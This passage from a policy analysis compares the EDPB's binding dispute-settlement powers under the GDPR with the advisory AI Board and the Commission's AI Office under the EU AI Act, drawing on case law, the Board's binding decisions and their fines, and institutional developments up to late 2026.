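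This argument is convincing for AI in lifts or medical devices, where a separate board would have disturbed a familiar system. It is weaker for software that ranks job applicants, because deciding whether a ranking is discriminatory requires judgements about rights as well as technical tests. It fails for police and border systems, where governments are the users and would be supervising themselves. Independent data protection authorities exist to prevent this. Article 74(8) of the Act partly reflects this concern by requiring member states to assign the supervision of many of these systems to data protection authorities or to bodies that meet the same conditions. But the central Board for these independent authorities is still made up of government representatives.

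The objection about cost applies more to Parliament's plan, with its own director, management board and staff, than to the leaner EDPB. The Commission's office would also cost money, since Viola expected it to employ around 100 people. Speed is a better argument for the Commission's office. The Commission could create it by its own decision in January 2024, while a separate body would have had to wait for the Act and then find premises, a director and a budget.

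*A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues* (Waem and Demircan, 2023) reports that Tudorache, Parliament's co-rapporteur, argued that no member state alone could properly handle the big companies. Only a few companies develop the most advanced general-purpose models, and 27 separate investigations of the same model would waste scarce expertise. This is a good reason for a single enforcer, though it need not be the Commission. It is also a reason to reject the EDPB as a model for this part of the Act. The EDPB relies on a lead authority to investigate, and the WhatsApp case showed that it can do little about gaps in that authority's file. Tudorache's argument therefore supports the Commission's powers under the final Act better than it supports a board of regulators.

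Defenders of the Commission can also point out that it answers to Parliament, which can question commissioners, scrutinise their spending and dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. But Parliament is unlikely to dismiss a Commission over a single AI case, and an independent body can be accountable too, as the late-2022 draft provided. Novelli and colleagues add that the AI Office's advice inside the Commission may be hard to trace, because the rules on access to documents allow the Commission to withhold commercially sensitive material. Supporters of independence also dispute the premise of the accountability argument, that political control is desirable here.

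### Legal limits on the powers of EU bodies

EU law restricts the powers that the institutions can give to other bodies. *Meroni v High Authority* (1958) concerned a scheme for subsidising scrap metal. The High Authority, the Commission's forerunner in the coal and steel community, had delegated the running of the scheme to two bodies under Belgian private law. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use could be reviewed against objective criteria. The Court ruled out delegating wide discretion to make policy, because that would shift responsibility to bodies the treaty had not provided for.

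The Court took a more permissive approach in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* in January 2014. An EU regulation allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban short selling, the sale of borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Britain argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The Court upheld the power because ESMA could use it only in defined circumstances, such as a threat to financial stability that national authorities had not adequately addressed. ESMA also had to consult other bodies and review its measures regularly, and the courts could examine its decisions.

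The two judgments would probably not have barred a binding dispute procedure for the AI Act. A body that decides whether a system breaks written rules, within a deadline and subject to appeal, has less discretion than ESMA has in a financial crisis. The power in the late-2022 draft to decide which authority was competent was even narrower. Parliament's Article 67 was more open to challenge, because the independent office would have had to judge whether a system that complied with the law was still too dangerous. Even that power might have been lawful if the Act had set clear criteria. A general power to write new rules for AI companies would have been much harder to defend.

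There is no sign that any negotiator invoked *Meroni* or the ESMA judgment against the independent AI Office. The presidency justified its choice by citing cost and existing expertise. Officials may have raised the legal limits in private, but those limits do not explain why Parliament had already given up most of the binding power before the trilogues began.

### A separate agency for enforcement

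Novelli and colleagues want the AI Board to have some means of correcting national decisions, but they do not simply propose to copy the EDPB. They suggest that the AI Office itself could become an agency with legal personality, like those for food safety and medicines. The agency would have a defined mission, more freedom from the Commission's political priorities, and the authority to issue binding decisions that companies could challenge in court.

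They also warn that an agency might lose touch with the rest of the EU's administration, or limit its workload by claiming responsibility only for "pure AI" and not for products that contain it. It might also pursue aims that conflict with the Commission's. To guard against this, they suggest regular evaluations, or units within the Commission that duplicate some of the agency's work. The second remedy would add to the cost that the presidency wanted to avoid.

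Research on existing agencies suggests that conflicts between an AI agency and the Commission would be limited, since most agencies keep close ties with the Commission department responsible for their field. These ties make an agency less risky, but they also weaken the case for creating one. If an AI agency had still followed DG CONNECT's lead, legal personality would have given it little independence.

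## How the two boards have performed, to December 2026

The EDPB has been settling disputes since 2020. The AI Board first met officially in September 2024, and the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EDPB's record is therefore long enough to test some of the arguments about binding powers, while the AI Board's is too short to show much about how well advice works.

### Twelve binding decisions

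The EDPB's *Binding Decisions* page lists one decision from 2020, two from 2021, five from 2022 and three from 2023. The EDPB adopted a twelfth in May 2026.

| Date | Subject | Fine that followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Twitter, data breach | €450,000 |
| July 2021 | Facebook and WhatsApp, data sharing (urgent request from Hamburg) | None |
| July 2021 | WhatsApp, transparency | €225 million |
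| June 2022 | Accor, a French hotel group, marketing emails | €600,000 |
| July 2022 | Instagram, children's data | €405 million |
| December 2022 | Facebook, targeted advertising | €210 million |
| December 2022 | Instagram, targeted advertising | €180 million |
| December 2022 | WhatsApp, service improvement | €5.5 million |
| April 2023 | Facebook, transfers of data to the United States | €1.2 billion |
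| August 2023 | TikTok, children's data | €345 million |
| October 2023 | Meta, targeted advertising (urgent request from Norway) | None, but a ban on the processing |
| May 2026 | VRT, a Belgian broadcaster, cookie banners | None, but the complaint was reopened |

Eight of the first eleven decisions arose from Irish drafts, and the two urgent requests also concerned companies for which Ireland is the lead authority. Only the Accor case had nothing to do with Ireland, so in its first years the procedure served mainly as a check on the Irish regulator.

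The fines total about €2.6 billion, but not all of that is due to the Board, since the Irish authority had usually proposed a fine of its own. The Board's influence is clearest in the largest fine, €1.2 billion against Meta, because the Irish authority had not wanted to fine the company at all. TechRadar's *EU issued over €1.2bn in GDPR fines in 2025* describes the Meta fine as the highest ever under the GDPR.

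Most cross-border cases never reach this stage. The EDPB (2026) counted 414 new cross-border cases and 572 final decisions under the one-stop shop in 2025, but no binding decisions. There were 350 new cases in 2024, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, and no binding decisions either.

The EDPB takes the two quiet years as a sign that national authorities agree more often. It may be right, since its earlier decisions had answered several of the questions that divided Ireland from the others, and an authority that expects to lose a dispute has a reason to give way before one starts. Ireland also fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 without a binding decision requiring it to. But authorities may also have stopped objecting because disputes take so much work, or Ireland may have finished fewer contentious cases. The numbers fit all of these explanations, so they are weak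 evidence that the threat of a binding decision is enough to bring regulators into agreement.

The 2026 decision concerned a much smaller case. Noyb, an Austrian privacy group, had complained to the Austrian authority about the cookie banners on VRT's website. The Belgian authority led the case and proposed to dismiss the complaint as an abuse of the right to complain. The Austrian authority objected. The EDPB (2026) announced in July that it had found no proof of abuse and had told the Belgian authority to examine the complaint on its merits and submit a new draft.

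This is the best recent evidence that supporters of the EDPB model have, because the AI Act has no equivalent. If the Belgian market surveillance authority refused to investigate a complaint about an AI system, no other regulator could make it do so.

### Where the time goes

In the WhatsApp transparency case, the European Data Protection Board took only about 6% of the 961 days between the opening of the inquiry and the Board's decision. The three cases that ended in binding decisions in December 2022 took even longer, having begun with complaints in 2018 (General Court, *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board*, 2025).

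These are the most contested cases, so they are a poor guide to how long an ordinary case takes. The EDPB's annual report gives timelines for individual cases but no average.

The EDPB can be slow. It took four months to decide the VRT dispute, which Belgium referred on 28 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces Belgian regulator to reconsider dismissed noyb cookie case*, although the question was fairly narrow. The statutory deadline starts only once the file is complete, so the preliminary stage can be long.

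On balance, this record supports Tudorache's argument for a single enforcer for the largest AI companies. Most of the known delay comes from relying on one national authority to investigate, and a stronger board at the end of the process would not change that. The record does not show that the Commission would be quicker, because it has not yet completed a comparable contested case under the AI Act.

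### Ireland's challenge to the Board

Ireland had accepted in its draft decisions that Meta and WhatsApp might be able to process users' data without consent, on the ground that the processing was necessary for their contracts with users. In the three decisions of December 2022, the EDPB rejected this reasoning and required Ireland to find infringements. It also thought the Irish investigations had been too narrow, and ordered new ones into whether the companies processed sensitive data, such as information about health, political opinions or sexual orientation.

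The Irish authority challenged only the orders to investigate. It argued that the Board could settle a dispute over a draft but could not tell an independent regulator to reopen its inquiry. On 29 January 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, dismissed the challenge. It also ordered the Irish authority to pay the Board's legal costs (The Irish Times, *European court dismisses Irish watchdog's case against EU data board*, 2025).

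According to the CJEU's summary of the reasoning, the GDPR requires the Board to decide every matter raised in a relevant and reasoned objection. If an objection is that the lead authority left something out, and the file contains too little to show whether the company broke the law, the Board must be able to order more work. The judges did not accept that cooperation between the authorities can never return to an earlier stage, or that such an order threatens the lead authority's independence.

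The judgment confirms that the EDPB can order a lead authority to gather more evidence, which weakens the objection that it can do little about gaps in the authority's file. But the remedy is slow: the people who complained in 2018 waited until 2022 for the order and until 2025 for a court to confirm it. The lead authority also still carries out the new investigation itself.

The General Court also held that the legal limits *Meroni* placed on EU bodies did not prevent the Board from having this power. The Board can use it only to correct a clearly identified gap with potentially significant consequences, its members must assess the matter collectively, and the courts can review the result. The ruling makes it harder to argue that EU law ruled out binding powers for the independent AI Office.

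### WhatsApp's right to sue

WhatsApp asked the General Court to annul the European Data Protection Board's 2021 decision, but in December 2022 the court refused to hear the case. It regarded the decision as an intermediate step, because Ireland had issued the fine, and said that WhatsApp should challenge the Irish decision in a national court.

The Court of Justice reversed this on 10 February 2026. According to the CJEU's press release *GDPR* (2026), the Board had taken a final position on everything referred to it, and the national authorities could not change the result. The Board's decision therefore affected WhatsApp directly, even though it was addressed only to regulators.

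Companies can now sue the Board directly instead of having to go through a national court first, and many were already trying to do so. The EDPB's annual report lists 15 court cases to which it was a party, and at least eight of its first eleven binding decisions have been the subject of one. Seven actions by companies were still pending, besides the WhatsApp case that the Court of Justice sent back.

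The ruling helps to answer the worry that a board of independent regulators would be accountable to nobody. But holding the Board to account in court is slow. Four and a half years after its decision on WhatsApp, the EU courts had settled only that the company was allowed to sue. The Commission has no advantage over the Board in this respect, since companies have long been able to challenge its decisions directly and often do.

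### The new rules on procedure

The European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025) to speed up slow cases. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 (eucrim, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*), but authorities do not have to apply it until April 2027.

The regulation gives a lead authority 15 months to submit a draft decision, or 12 in simple cases. The authority can extend the 15-month deadline once, by up to 12 months, if the case is exceptionally complex. Within the first three months, it must send the other authorities a summary of the main issues and the planned scope of the investigation, and they have four weeks to comment. If they object to a draft decision, the lead authority has three months to revise it or refer the dispute to the Board.

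These deadlines would have made little difference in the WhatsApp transparency case. Ireland took just over 24 months to produce its draft, well beyond the normal limit but within the 27 months that an extension allows. It then referred the dispute a little over four months after the objection period ended, so the new limit would have saved about six weeks.

The penalties for lateness are mild. A decision issued after the deadline is still valid, but a complainant who sues over an authority's inaction can rely on the delay. If a lead authority misses even an extended deadline, another authority that has warned of a need to act may take provisional measures in its own country without proving urgency.

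The EDPB's new role at the start of a case may be a more important change. If the authorities cannot agree on the scope of an investigation that began with a complaint, the lead authority must ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. The Board could then correct an investigation that is too narrow before it has run for years. But authorities that don't comment on the scope at this stage mostly lose the right to object to it later. The procedure does not cover investigations that an authority opens on its own initiative, such as Ireland's investigation of WhatsApp.

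Parliament and the Council responded to the delays by strengthening the Board and keeping the decentralised system, rather than moving the largest cases to the Commission. This suggests that they still think the model suits data protection, where the treaty requires independent authorities. It is weaker evidence about AI, because they chose differently there.

### The AI Board's first ten meetings

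The AI Board held its first official meeting on 10 September 2024, after a preparatory one in June, according to Agence Europe's *AI Board holds first orientation meeting*. The European Commission lists ten meetings up to 18 November 2026, or about one every three months. The EDPB held its 114th plenary in January 2026, less than eight years after it began work, an average of about 15 a year. The gap reflects the boards' different jobs as much as their effort, because a body that has to decide cases within weeks needs to meet more often than one that gives advice.

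The AI Board's chair has rotated among the member states. Poland chaired the third meeting (European Commission, 2025) and Cyprus the eighth. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* that some governments wanted to elect the chair instead, but they could not agree on how to change the rules. He expected the rotation to last until at least June 2026.

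The AI Board's chair serves for six months, compared with five years for the EDPB's elected chair, and so has little time to build up authority over the Commission, which runs the AI Board's secretariat. The arrangement also ties the Board closely to the governments' negotiations. In March 2026, for example, Cyprus, which then held the Council's presidency, briefed the Board on the talks over the Digital Omnibus, the law amending the AI Act. The critics who wanted a more independent AI Board have a good case on this point.

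Sub-groups do much of the Board's detailed work. One deals with technical standards and has asked national delegations where the Act needs more of them. Another worked with the EU's medical device regulators on answers to questions about how the Act and the medical device rules fit together. This useful work supports the view that national regulators can pool their knowledge without binding powers.

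It is much harder to say whether the Board's advice changes anything. Its most prominent decisions concern two voluntary codes of practice, one for general-purpose AI models and one for labelling AI-generated content. The Board and the Commission found both codes adequate, so these decisions do not show whether the Commission would have listened if the Board had disagreed. The closest thing to evidence of influence is that the second draft of the labelling code took in comments that member states had sent through the Board, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026). But the drafters had also considered written comments from hundreds of companies, researchers and others, so this does not show that the Board had special influence.

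The AI Board has also had a problem that the EDPB never had, because several member states, including Germany, missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming their AI authorities. Data protection authorities already existed when the GDPR created the EDPB. An AI Board with the power to settle disputes between national regulators would have started work before some of those regulators had been chosen. Making the data protection authorities the national AI regulators, as they suggested in 2021, would have avoided this problem, whatever its other drawbacks.

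### The AI Office and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, well above the 100 or so that Viola had expected, and over 40 of them worked in its safety unit. The EDPB relies more on outside help for its technical work on AI. In 2025 it published a single external expert's report on the privacy risks of large language models, and it ran a training course on auditing AI for 50 people from 24 countries. It also widened its ChatGPT taskforce to cover generative AI in general, so that authorities can exchange information about companies with no office in Europe. A permanent staff is probably better for examining the most advanced models, which favours the Commission's side of the argument, although staff numbers alone do not show how well the office uses its people.

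There is also too little evidence to judge the office as an enforcer. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026. The four months since then are about as long as the EDPB spent on the VRT dispute, and far less than Ireland needed for its first WhatsApp draft. The main objection to the Commission is that it will go easy on companies it also wants to promote, and testing that will take a few difficult cases.

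The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office more to do. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to make it solely responsible for AI systems whose provider had also made the underlying general-purpose model, except those in products covered by EU safety law. The proposal also added AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National governments wanted their own authorities to keep more of the responsibility, and the exceptions came to include law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions.

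Centralising supervision removes some disputes, since national authorities cannot disagree about a system that only the Commission supervises. But it also makes the Commission's conflict of interest matter more. Police and border systems are exceptions that remain with national authorities, although the case for an independent central body is strongest there.

The Omnibus also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for stand-alone software such as recruitment tools and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most disagreements between national authorities over such systems will arise only after the rules apply, so the way the Commission settles them will not be properly tested until then.

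The amended Act changed little for the AI Board, which remains advisory. The EDPB and the EDPS had asked for the EDPB to become an observer on the Board in their joint opinion on the Omnibus, which was on the agenda of the plenary on 20 January 2026, according to the minutes (EDPB, 2026). Article 65, as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still names only the EDPS as an observer. Moldova, which is not an EU member, became an observer that summer, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*.

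The refusal probably matters less than it seems. The EDPS is a member of the EDPB and can raise the EDPB's concerns, and the AI Board can invite other bodies to individual meetings. The EDPB is also writing joint guidelines with the Commission, including the AI Office, on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together. As an observer, the EDPB would have had no vote, and the AI Board's votes are not binding.
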